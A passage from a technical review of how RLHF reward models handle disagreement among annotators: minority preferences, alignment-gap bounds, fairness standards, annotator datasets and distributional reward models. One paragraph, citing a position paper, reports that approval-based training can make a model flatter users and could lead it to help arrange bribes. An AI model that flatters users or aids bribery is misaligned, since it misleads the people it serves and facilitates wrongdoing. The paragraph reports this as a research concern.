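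Xiao and colleagues' remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. The best policy then produces responses in the proportions that the reward model implies. Their first version made OPT-1.3B write unnatural text, because almost all strings of tokens are meaningless and the bonus rewarded producing them too. A revised version applies the bonus only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy. It reduced the paper's measure of mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Since the target was a single pooled reward model, these results don't show that any annotator group received more of what it wanted.

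The paper later appeared in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, according to the University of Pennsylvania. Slocum and colleagues have since refined the diagnosis by separating the KL penalty into two parts, one that keeps the policy close to the reference policy and one that keeps its output varied. A developer can then increase variety without tying the policy more tightly to the reference. If the reference policy is uniform, the output shares match the vote shares exactly at one setting.

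In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, Slocum and colleagues got the best results from an intermediate setting, and they suggest that noise may explain this. In the preference dataset they used, annotators disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and researchers believe that much of this disagreement is random error. A policy that reproduces vote shares also reproduces the errors, while one that favours the majority filters some of them out. Anyone who wants to protect minority preferences in this way therefore needs a way to tell them from mistakes.

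*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) confirms that Nash learning can also settle on a single response, so it doesn't solve the problem either. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) covers a broader class of games between policies, in which the payoff is a smooth function of the vote share, and proves that none of them can reproduce annotators' preferences exactly.

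A model's outputs can collapse to a narrow range even when annotators agree. GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, find that collapse follows from the objective itself, whichever algorithm optimises it. In one task they consider, a program checks the answers and several correct answers earn the same reward. Equal rewards leave the relative odds of two correct answers as they were in the reference policy, so a rare correct answer stays rare compared with a common one. A narrow range of outputs is therefore weak evidence that a majority of annotators outvoted a minority.

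### The alignment gap and its lower bounds

For the standard training objective, the alignment gap has a simple exact form. Substituting the formula for the group's best policy into the definition gives

alignment gap = β × KL(trained policy, group's best policy)

The gap is zero only if the trained policy is the group's best policy. If two groups have different best policies, no single policy can bring both gaps to zero.

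Chakraborty and colleagues go further and try to prove a minimum size for the gap under pooled training. They assume that every reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. Their Lemma 1 concerns the distance between the weights in the pooled reward model and the weights that would describe one group:

distance between weights ≥ ε(1 − s) / (4D)

Here, s is the group's share of the judgements and D is an upper limit on the size of the features. With two groups, ε is the difference between their probabilities of choosing the same response. With more groups, it measures how much further this group's preferences are from some comparison group's than the next-furthest group's are. The bound grows as a group becomes smaller or more distinctive. In the proof, Chakraborty and colleagues identify the "minority" by how far its preferences are from the others', so it could be a large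 group.

The lemma's proof is sound if the pooled reward model reproduces the overall vote share for every pair of responses, which it doesn't always do. In the earlier example with three responses, the pooled model predicted that 58% of annotators would prefer a response that only 40% preferred.

Theorem 1 turns the lemma into a claim about the policy:

alignment gap ≥ λ × ε(1 − s) / (64 × β² × L × D²)

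The number λ measures how well the features distinguish responses, and L is one divided by the smallest probability that the policies assign to any response.

The published proof doesn't establish this formula. It derives a bound that depends on the square of the distance between the weights, then substitutes the lemma's bound on that distance. Squaring the lemma's bound should give ε²(1 − s)² / (16D²), but Chakraborty and colleagues write ε(1 − s) / (16D²), having squared only the denominator. Since ε and 1 − s are both less than 1, this makes the bound larger than their argument justifies. Earlier steps also omit a factor of β, use L where L² belongs, and drop the constants that make each policy's probabilities add up to one.

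A small example shows that the formula itself can be wrong. Suppose 80% of annotators choose A over B 50.5% of the time, and the other 20% choose A and B equally often. Let β be 1, let the reference policy be uniform, and let a single feature equal +1 for A and −1 for B, so that λ is 2 and D is 1. The policy from pooled training produces A 50.4% of the time, while the minority's best policy produces it 50% of the time. The minority's alignment gap is about 0.000032, but Theorem 1's lower bound is about 0.000062. The error matters most when the groups nearly agree, because the true gap shrinks with the square of their disagreement, while the stated bound shrinks only in proportion to it.

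When groups disagree strongly, the formula in Theorem 1 can be too weak to be useful. Suppose the 80% choose A nine times out of ten and the 20% choose B nine times out of ten, with β at 0.1 and everything else as before. The pooled vote is 74% for A, and training produces A almost every time. The minority's gap is about 2.2, the full difference in reward between the response it wants and the one it gets. Theorem 1 guarantees only that the gap is at least about 0.0000000006, because its L becomes enormous when a policy makes some response very improbable.

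The qualitative conclusion survives, because it needs only the exact formula for the gap. But Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result for training with a single reward, and the impossibility applies to every single policy when groups conflict, however a developer trained it. In the strong-disagreement example, other policies distribute the loss differently:

| Policy | Output share of B | Majority's gap | Minority's gap | Average gap per annotator |
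|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.003% | 0.00 | 2.20 | 0.44 |
| A 80%, B 20% | 20% | 0.39 | 1.71 | 0.65 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 50% | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

Pooled training leaves the minority worst off, but it also has the lowest average gap. A critic of pooled rewards has to show either that another policy would have served the minority better without making others much worse off, or that the minority's loss should count for more than it does in an average.

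### Simulated minorities

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested pooled training with simulated annotators. In one experiment, GPT-4 simulated users from two groups. One preferred responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other preferred responses that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The researchers trained a single reward model on both groups' judgements, changed the ratio of the two groups between runs, and measured prediction accuracy for each group on test data. The last column below averages the two accuracies, weighted by group size.

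| Ratio of majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Accuracy weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.69 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.65 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.69 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.69 |

Most of the damage occurs by the time one group is twice as large as the other. At that ratio, the reward model's accuracy in predicting the minority's choices falls below 0.5, which is worse than chance. A shortage of minority data alone would push accuracy toward 0.5, so a lower value suggests that the reward model has learned the majority's preference and applies it to people who want the opposite.

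An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the minority's loss of accuracy. Weighted by group size, accuracy is 0.69 at both 1:1 and 10:1, although the minority's accuracy drops by 28 points. A developer who draws a test set from the same annotators as the training set would get something close to this weighted figure. The paper's own "total" column falls from 0.686 to 0.568 because it is the plain average of the two groups' accuracies, which at 10:1 gives each minority user ten times the weight of a majority user.

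The experiment has a built-in conflict, because no response can suit a child and also suit only a specialist. It therefore shows which group loses when one of them must, and the size of the effect depends on how strongly Chakraborty and colleagues made the groups' preferences conflict. Each group also had only ten test users.

Another of their experiments, on IMDb film reviews, provides stronger evidence against pooling. The group that supplied 80% of the judgements cared only that reviews were positive, while the group that supplied the other 20% cared only that they were short. A review can be both, but when Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the pooled judgements, it produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. Training with a max-min objective produced reviews that were positive and short, so the minority's loss was largely avoidable.

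This could happen even though nobody objected to brevity. If two reviews are equally positive, the minority picks the shorter one and the majority splits evenly, so the shorter review wins 60% of the vote. If two reviews are equally long, the more positive one wins 90%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these votes correspond to reward differences of 0.41 and 2.20, so being more positive raises the reward over five times as much as being shorter does. If a longer review can sound more positive, the policy will therefore add words.

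*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, seems at first to confirm these results. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 annotators who preferred concise, detailed or technical responses. One reward model fitted to everyone's judgements was 56.2% accurate for what they call the majority group, but only 41.2% and 40.3% accurate for two minority groups. Fitting separate reward models to clusters of annotators raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

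However, Gopinadh and colleagues gave each of the three groups 20 annotators, so there was no majority, and group size can't explain the differences. The pooled reward model also did worse than guessing overall, which makes it a poor stand-in for ordinary preference training. It was a simple logistic regression on fixed numerical summaries of the text, and the experiment didn't train a policy. About a quarter of the 971 comparisons were for testing, or roughly 80 per group, which is few enough that chance could account for a good part of the gap. At most, the experiment suggests that one reward model can fit some groups better than others even when the groups are the same size.

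### When losing a vote is unfair

None of these measures determines how much neglect is acceptable. When preferences conflict, somebody gets less than they wanted, and people disagree about when that is unfair.

By the standard of average welfare, a minority has no complaint if the majority gains more in total than the minority loses. Pooled training meets this standard in the table of alignment gaps above, where both groups care equally strongly and one is four times as large. It fails in the Pell Grant case, where a few students lose a great deal so that many gain a little. By this standard, therefore, pooled training is flawed because it ignores how strongly people feel, but letting a majority outvote a minority is not in itself a flaw.

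Chakraborty and colleagues instead use what they call the egalitarian rule, taken from the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice, under which society should maximise the welfare of whoever has least. For the alignment gaps in the table, this would mean choosing the even split, which more than halves the minority's gap but more than doubles the average gap. The choice also doesn't depend on how many people are in the worst-off group. If the minority made up 1% of annotators instead of 20%, the even split would still have the smallest worst gap, though always producing A would lower the average gap from 1.03 to about 0.02.

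A developer who gives priority to the worst-off also has to decide which groups to count. Combining a badly served group with a larger, satisfied one can hide the smaller group's loss, while dividing annotators finely enough will nearly always reveal a few people whom the policy suits very badly.

Kim and colleagues propose proportional influence, which requires the policy's probability of producing each response to be at least a fixed fraction of the share of annotators who rank it first. In the strictest version, the probability equals that share. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship, because it is equivalent to picking one annotator at random and using their favourite. It also discourages dishonest voting, since naming a false favourite can only reduce the chance of getting the real one. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses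 it as the main example of a rule that resists such manipulation.

Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to apply the strict version. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses a, b, c and the other half ranks them c, b, a. In a second population, half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b. Every comparison splits 50–50 in both populations, but nobody in the first ranks b top, while half of the second does. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-choice shares are consistent with the comparisons and guarantee a weaker form of proportionality.

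Proportional influence also has a practical drawback. A policy that produces B 20% of the time gives it to a random fifth of users, most of whom prefer A, rather than to the 20% who want it. This is why the 80–20 policy in the table has a higher average gap than pooled training. Proportionality makes more sense where variety is useful in itself. For example, Slocum and colleagues would prefer a model to reflect the range of public views when asked how best to reduce income inequality. But a user who asks for a medical result to be explained at the right reading level gains little if the explanation they wanted sometimes goes to other people.

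Being outvoted on several preferences may also be worse than being outvoted on one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, points out that someone with minority preferences on formality, detail and communication style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. If each minority preference were held by 20% of people, independently of the others, 49% of people would be in the minority on at least one and fewer than 1% on all three. Most people could accept being outvoted occasionally in order to share a model. If the preferences tend to occur together, as they might among people from the same culture, the group in the minority on all three is larger and has a stronger case that it is being treated unfairly.

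For Gopinadh and colleagues, training is fair only if the procedure preserves each group's distinct preferences while fitting the reward model. Pooling the groups' preferences is then unfair by definition, even if every group is satisfied with the result. The procedure matters for accountability, because nobody can later find out what a group wanted if the training data no longer show it. But preserving the preferences doesn't determine what a single policy should do when they conflict.

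All of these standards assume that a group's preferences deserve some weight. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, object that some preferences should not be honoured, whoever holds them. They propose a minimum standard that no group's preferences can override. It requires an AI system to be competent, but only within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The system could still adapt to differences in language, tone and legitimate value judgements.

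Much of their case concerns common preferences. People reward agreement more reliably than correction, so training on approval can produce a model that flatters them. Where bribery is an ordinary way to get things done, a model that followed local preferences might help users arrange bribes. The objection is therefore not a general argument for siding with majorities. The minimum standard would help a minority that prefers accurate answers to popular misconceptions and hurt one that prefers false answers.

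The standard is easier to apply to disputes that facts can settle, such as whether a vaccine claim is true, than to disputes over how long a film review should be or whether an explanation should suit a child or a specialist. Lawfulness can also conflict with honesty. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that Europe's "right to be forgotten", which lets people have certain search results about them removed, requires omissions that are dishonest under their definition. They would comply with such laws as narrowly as possible and disclose the omissions where they can.

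Prediction accuracy, the alignment gap and output share treat every preference alike, so a group that wants fabricated evidence can have the same alignment gap as a group that wants plainer language. Evaluators therefore need to know what a group wants before they can say that its alignment gap is a sign of neglect.

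## How much real annotator groups differ

Chakraborty and colleagues chose how strongly their simulated groups disagreed. Researchers who measure disagreement among real annotators find a great deal of it between individuals, but mostly modest average differences between groups defined by recorded traits.

### Ratings from two countries

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained models on different groups' ratings. Each participant rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings. Every prompt concerned gender. A small language model without safety filtering wrote the responses, sometimes under instructions to answer as a Republican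 voter or a believer in patriarchy. This material probably provokes more disagreement than ordinary requests.

On average, about three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases. The rate is high partly because any difference on the five-point scale counts, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people choosing points at random would differ 96% of the time.

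Ali and colleagues also estimated how gender, age, politics, ethnicity and country affected the ratings, holding the other traits constant. Seven differences were statistically significant:

| Quality | Groups compared | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if 50% of the second group agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Men and women | 0.82 | 45% |
| Stereotypical bias | Men and women | 0.79 | 44% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives and liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
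| Sensitivity | Black and White participants | 1.58 | 61% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives and liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
| Emotional awareness | Black and White participants | 1.44 | 59% |
| Helpfulness | Ages 51–60 and 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |

In the first result, men's odds of agreeing that a response was toxic were 18% lower than those of otherwise similar women, though Ali and colleagues describe this as men rating responses 18% less toxic. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. The last column converts the other results in the same way.

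The analysis included 70 such comparisons, so three or four would probably have looked significant by chance. The two results for conservatives have the weakest statistical support. Living in Germany rather than the United States made no significant difference to any of the five qualities, and neither politics nor ethnicity made a significant difference to toxicity.

These differences in ratings don't necessarily mean that the groups prefer different responses, since a group that rates every response half a point higher still ranks them in the same order. Black participants may have rated emotional awareness higher because they used the scale more generously, because they had a different idea of what emotional awareness is, or both.

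Ali and colleagues tested whether these differences affect a model's behaviour by using DPO to fine-tune seven models on one group's ratings at a time. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 0.046. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. These effects are statistically significant but small, since both scales run from 0 to 1. The ethnicity comparison also uses little data, because 138 Black participants rated five responses each, which gives only 690 ratings per quality.

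OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini assigned these scores. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with it about 85% of the time, but the participants never judged the trained models. The experiment is therefore evidence that the choice of raters slightly changes a model's output. Finding out whether each group is better off with a model trained on its own ratings would require members of every group to judge every model.

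### Majority votes and complete ratings

Ali and colleagues' most striking result concerns what a developer does when raters disagree. They trained models on the toxicity ratings in five ways and measured how far toxicity fell below that of the untrained models:

| Training labels | Labels per response | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | About 3 | 0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | 1 | 0.229 |
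| Majority rating | 1 | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating, chosen at random | 1 | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 1, for about 15% of responses | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues take this as a sign that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many labels as majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues don't report correcting for the difference. The poor result for unanimous ratings could come mostly from a lack of data.

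Data volume can't be the whole explanation, however, because averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it also leaves one label per response. Averaging discards disagreement, though, because ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3. A model trained on averages therefore can't distinguish a divided group from an indifferent one. The result for averaging suggests that the benefit came from using information from all the raters and didn't depend on preserving their disagreement.

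Majority voting also works badly with so few raters and five possible ratings. When a response has three raters who all choose different ratings, or two who disagree, there is no majority, and Ali and colleagues break the tie at random. Majority voting therefore often amounted to picking one person's rating, which would explain why it did little better than random selection. A comparison with dozens of raters per response would be a fairer test of whether outvoting a minority does harm.

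Even if the 53% figure held up in such a test, a less toxic model might not serve a minority group better. GPT-4o-mini applied one definition of toxicity to every model, while the participants disagreed about what was toxic. If a minority group saw nothing wrong with blunt language, a model that avoided it more strictly could suit that group worse. Keeping every rating may well make a model safer by GPT-4o-mini's standard, but none of these scores measures how well the model suits any group.

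Hate-speech classification raises the same problem with fewer possible labels. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts that three annotators each labelled hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one classifier on majority labels and another on the proportions of votes, so that a 2–1 split became 67% and 33%. A third learned to predict each of 106 annotators' labels and averaged the predictions.

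| Classifier | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Vote proportions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| Separate annotators, averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can fix the problem and that developers need to change how they collect annotations, for example by using a graduated scale of harm. But measuring accuracy requires one right answer per post. On disputed posts that is presumably the majority label, so a classifier that sided with the dissenting annotator would be marked wrong. Averaging the 106 separate predictions also combines the minority's with the majority's again, as they acknowledge. On disputed posts, about 30% of each classifier's predictions matched a minority annotator, whichever labels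 it had learned from.

The confidence figures are more useful because they show that the classifier trained on majority labels was most confident when it misclassified posts that divided annotators. Overall accuracy did not reveal this, since it was about 69% for all three classifiers.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the best comparison for preference training itself. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual judgements behind two public datasets that had previously been released only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even after Zhang and colleagues excluded cases in which nobody had more than a slight preference.

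Zhang and colleagues then fitted Bradley–Terry reward models to MultiPref, first with majority labels and then with every judgement. On new pairs, they recorded the probability that each model gave to the response it favoured:

| Test pairs | Majority labels | Every judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree | 79% | 67% |
| Annotators diverge | 80% | 66% |

A reward model that had learned the vote shares would give a much higher probability when annotators agreed than when they diverged. Keeping every judgement made the reward model less confident, but it lowered confidence equally on pairs that divided people and pairs that didn't. The result was only slightly better with HelpSteer2, where the model trained on every judgement gave 72% when annotators agreed and 68% when they diverged.

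In the earlier arithmetic, the fitted probability matched the vote share exactly, but that assumed two responses and unlimited data. A real reward model is trained on only a few judgements per pair and has to predict from the text alone whether a new pair will divide people. Keeping the dissenting judgements in the training data was not enough for an ordinary reward model to detect disagreement.

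### Why annotators disagree

Filtering out dissent would be reasonable if most of it came from carelessness. Zhang and colleagues read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of them then tested the list by independently classifying 50 more pairs from each dataset. A dispute can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
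|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The samples are small and the three readers agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But errors would have to be far more common than the readers found to explain most of the disputes. When annotators disagree about a response that contains an error, it doesn't always mean one of them was careless, since two people can notice the same mistake and differ over how much it matters.

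Some of these causes resemble conflicts that researchers have simulated. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated a conflict between a child's reading level and a specialist's. This corresponds roughly to technical complexity, which is a factor in only a tenth of disputes. Their other conflict, over length, is the most common cause in both datasets. Disputes about length or headings have no obvious connection with age, ethnicity or politics, so a developer who recorded only those traits might miss the people the model suits worst.

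HateXplain provides a different kind of evidence against carelessness, because its annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues compared the highlighting on posts where the only disagreement was between "hateful" and "offensive". In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. These annotators had evidently read the post but disagreed about where offensive language becomes hateful.

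Disputes over whether a post was hateful or offensive made up 42.6% of all disagreements in the test data. Muhumuza and colleagues call this a concentration at the boundary between hate and offence, although in the other 57.4% at least one annotator thought the post was normal. With three annotators per post and no demographic data, they can't establish whether the thresholds differ between demographic groups, and they accept that some of the disagreements may be mistakes.

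### Larger and broader samples

Some datasets record more about their annotators. DICES, published in 2023 by a team led by Lora Aroyo, collected safety ratings of conversations between people and chatbots. In one part, 104 annotators gave 36,050 ratings of 350 conversations, so nearly every annotator rated every conversation. A 60–40 split among 104 people is much less likely to be chance than a 2–1 split among three, so DICES is well suited to separating real disagreement from noise.

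The PRISM Alignment Project (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country. If half of 20 people prefer a response, the true share among people like them could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. A sample like this can cover many viewpoints without measuring most countries' preferences precisely.

The Community Alignment dataset, from Zhang and Milli's team (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025), contains almost 200,000 comparisons from annotators in five countries. Ali and colleagues report that, in the same project, 21 leading language models varied much less in their preferences than about 15,000 people in those countries.

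Annotators usually choose between responses that models wrote, and when those responses vary little from model to model, the resulting datasets may understate how far apart groups are. Someone who wants an answer that no model offers can only pick the less unsatisfactory response, and may then appear to agree with everybody else. Zhang and Milli's team used a new method of sampling candidate responses to widen the choice.

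### What demographic traits predict

Demographic groups can differ on average while their members still disagree widely among themselves. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. For toxicity, alpha was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.35 among White participants, 0.38 among both men and women, 0.39 among liberals and 0.44 among Black participants. Even among Black participants, who agreed with each other most, disagreement was 56% of the level expected by chance. A developer who knew that a rater was conservative would know little about how that person would rate a particular response.

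In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to use annotators' demographics to predict their labels. They combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators. They trained Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict how a given annotator would label a text. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, an arbitrary identity number, or both.

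When the test annotators had also appeared in training, demographic information helped a little on new texts. Annotators' identity numbers helped much more, and adding demographics to them didn't help further. When the annotators were new, neither helped. Identity numbers can't help with annotators the model hasn't seen, but age, gender, race and education should have helped if the model had learned how those traits relate to people's judgements.

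Orlikowski and colleagues explain the contrast by noting that the model improved mainly for annotators with unusual combinations of traits. If only one annotator in a dataset is a Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her as precisely as an ID number would. The model had learned the habits of such individuals, which were little help in predicting how other people with the same traits would respond.

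This matters for preference training because almost none of a language model's users labeled its training data. Giving a reward model its annotators' demographics could improve its predictions of their choices without making it any more accurate for the users it is supposed to represent. Developers should therefore test it on annotators, as well as texts, that were left out of training.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, argue that tests on individuals make demographic information look less useful than it is. They divide a judgement into three parts:

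judgement = shared baseline + demographic deviation + individual remainder

The baseline is how a broad population sees the text, and the deviation is how a person's demographic profile shifts that view. In DICES and two other datasets on offensiveness, this deviation is small compared with the differences between annotators that demographics don't explain. No single trait explains more than 6.2% of the variation between annotators of the same item, and in DICES none explains more than 1.7%. Overall agreement is between 63% and 71%, and two annotators from the same group agree at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

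Such small figures are compatible with group differences that a developer would care about. If 55% of one group and 45% of another equally large group find a post offensive, group membership explains only 1% of the variation in their judgments. Knowing someone's group improves the accuracy of a guess about that person's judgment from 50% to 55%. On the same assumptions, a trait that explained 6.2% of the variation would mean a gap of about 25 points between the groups, and the 3.1-point difference in agreement would correspond to a gap of about 18 points.

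Averaging over many people mostly cancels out individuals' differences from their group but preserves the group's own deviation. Wang and colleagues therefore compared predictions for individuals, groups and whole populations of annotators. Adding demographic information left accuracy for individuals at around 59% when they prompted existing models, and slightly lowered it when they trained models for the task. For whole populations, it reduced the prompted models' mean squared error from 0.191 to 0.132, or to 0.128 when the models also had to reason about how the text might affect the annotator's group.

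Part of that population-level improvement may come from the method of comparison. A model that sees only the post has the same input for every annotator, so its yes-or-no answers tend to be identical and average close to 0 or 1. If 40% of people find a post offensive, answering "no" every time gives a squared error of 0.16. A model that answered "yes" for a random 30% of annotators would have an error of 0.01 without knowing anything about them. Demographic profiles vary the input, so they could reduce this error even if they carried no real information.

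A fairer comparison uses the models' direct estimates of the share of people who would object, which can take values between 0 and 1 in either case. Demographic information with reasoning reduced the prompted models' error on these estimates from 0.065 to 0.050, partly because it made them less likely to predict a consensus. Without it, the models estimated for 37% of posts that fewer than 10% of people would object. With it, they did so for 26% of posts, and the true figure was 17%. Describing a particular annotator may help partly because it signals that people differ.

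The models also learned a little about particular groups. When they reasoned explicitly about demographics, their predictions followed each group's general tendency to find posts more or less offensive. They were worse at predicting when a group would depart from that tendency on a specific post, and their best results there were less than four percentage points above chance. Wang and colleagues tested only judgements of offensiveness, so demographics may matter more or less for other preferences.

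Group membership should also matter more in some cases than these averages suggest. According to Muhumuza and colleagues, *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argued that the majority label may be systematically wrong when a statement is aimed at a demographic group that makes up a minority of the annotators, and found that modelling the targeted group's ratings recovers information that the majority label loses. Orlikowski and colleagues likewise note that demographic effects seem strongest when a text concerns the annotator's own identity, as when LGBTQ annotators judge homophobic content.

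An average over all posts could hide disagreements about particular posts. One of Wang and colleagues' models correctly predicted that a Japanese annotator would object to a post on a historically sensitive topic that most annotators found inoffensive. Japanese annotators were generally less likely than others to call posts offensive, so a single adjustment for nationality would have wrongly lowered the predicted chance of an objection.

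Later results favour information about the individual annotator. Orlikowski and colleagues found that identity numbers improved predictions of both single judgements and disagreement between annotators. They also cite a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues in which attitudes related to the task mattered more than demographics. The evidence on demographics remains mixed. Wang and colleagues list studies from 2026 that found gains for some traits, but several earlier studies that reported gains never compared demographics with identity numbers, so their models may have been identifying individuals, as Orlikowski and colleagues' model did.

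### Three ways to define a minority group

A developer can define a minority by a recorded trait, by a pattern of opinion, or person by person, and the three definitions protect different people. Suppose a demographic group supplies 20% of the annotators, and 60% of its members prefer response B, compared with 40% of everyone else. This 20-point difference is larger than most in Ali and colleagues' data. Yet group members who prefer B make up 12% of all annotators, while people outside the group who prefer B make up 32%, so almost three quarters of those who prefer B are not in the group. If the developer gives extra weight to the demographic group, the 40% of its members who prefer A also count as support for B unless the training method keeps their judgements separate.

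Defining the minority by opinion would group all of B's supporters together, and it would cover disputes over length and format that demographic records don't explain. But it requires enough judgements from each annotator to reveal a pattern, and five ratings per person, as in Ali and colleagues' study, are probably too few. Finding such groups from judgements alone also raises other statistical problems.

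The evidence on prediction best supports modeling each annotator individually, but this approach needs the most data. Across Orlikowski and colleagues' datasets, annotators supplied an average of about 41 to 350 labels each, and what the model learned about them did not generalize to other people. A developer would therefore have to collect similar information from each user, or match users to annotators with similar opinions.

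Demographic groups are still useful for checking a finished model, because an evaluator can average over many members and detect a difference that wouldn't be visible in any one of them. The evaluator should also report how much opinions vary within each group, because a policy that pleases 60% of a group's members may suit the other 40% badly.

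## How a reward model predicts a distribution of judgements

A developer can use a distributional reward model to represent disagreement without demographic records or a separate model for each annotator. However, the predicted distribution is anonymous, so it may show that a fifth of annotators would probably dislike a response, but not who they are or whether the same people would dislike the next one.

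Distributional reward models differ in the data they need. Distributional preference learning (Siththaranjan and colleagues) uses ordinary pairwise comparisons. The Distributional Preference Reward Model, described in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), needs several ratings of every response.

### Learning a spread from comparisons

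Distributional preference learning replaces a response's single score with a distribution of utilities, which is meant to cover the values the response takes as the hidden context varies. In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and these define a normal distribution. The model treats a comparison as two independent draws, one from each response's distribution, and the higher draw wins. This gives

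P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If an annotator preferred A, the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

Suppose A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5. The model then predicts that A wins 92% of the time. Raising A's standard deviation to 2 lowers the prediction to 69%. This change raises the loss from 0.08 to 0.38 when A wins, but lowers it from 2.54 to 1.16 when B wins. Training therefore tends to widen the distributions of responses that often lose despite having the higher mean.

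An ordinary reward model could also predict 69% by giving A and B closer scores, but its predictions would differ once a third response, C, is added. If C has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, A's wide distribution means that A beats B 69% of the time and C 31% of the time, while C beats B almost always. A Bradley–Terry model that matched both of A's results would put C 1.56 points above B and predict that C beats B only 83% of the time. A response that does badly against weak opponents but well against strong ones is therefore evidence of a wide distribution. In most preference datasets, each response appears in only one or a few comparisons, so the reward model has to learn this pattern across similar responses.

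The categorical version replaces the normal distribution with probabilities for a set of evenly spaced utility values, u₁ to uₙ. The distribution can then have two peaks, as it should if the annotators fall into two camps. The predicted probability adds up every combination of values in which A wins:

P(A preferred to B) = Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | A) × p(uⱼ | B) × w(i, j)

The weight w is 1 if uᵢ is higher than uⱼ, 0 if it is lower, and ½ if they are equal. The loss is again the negative logarithm.

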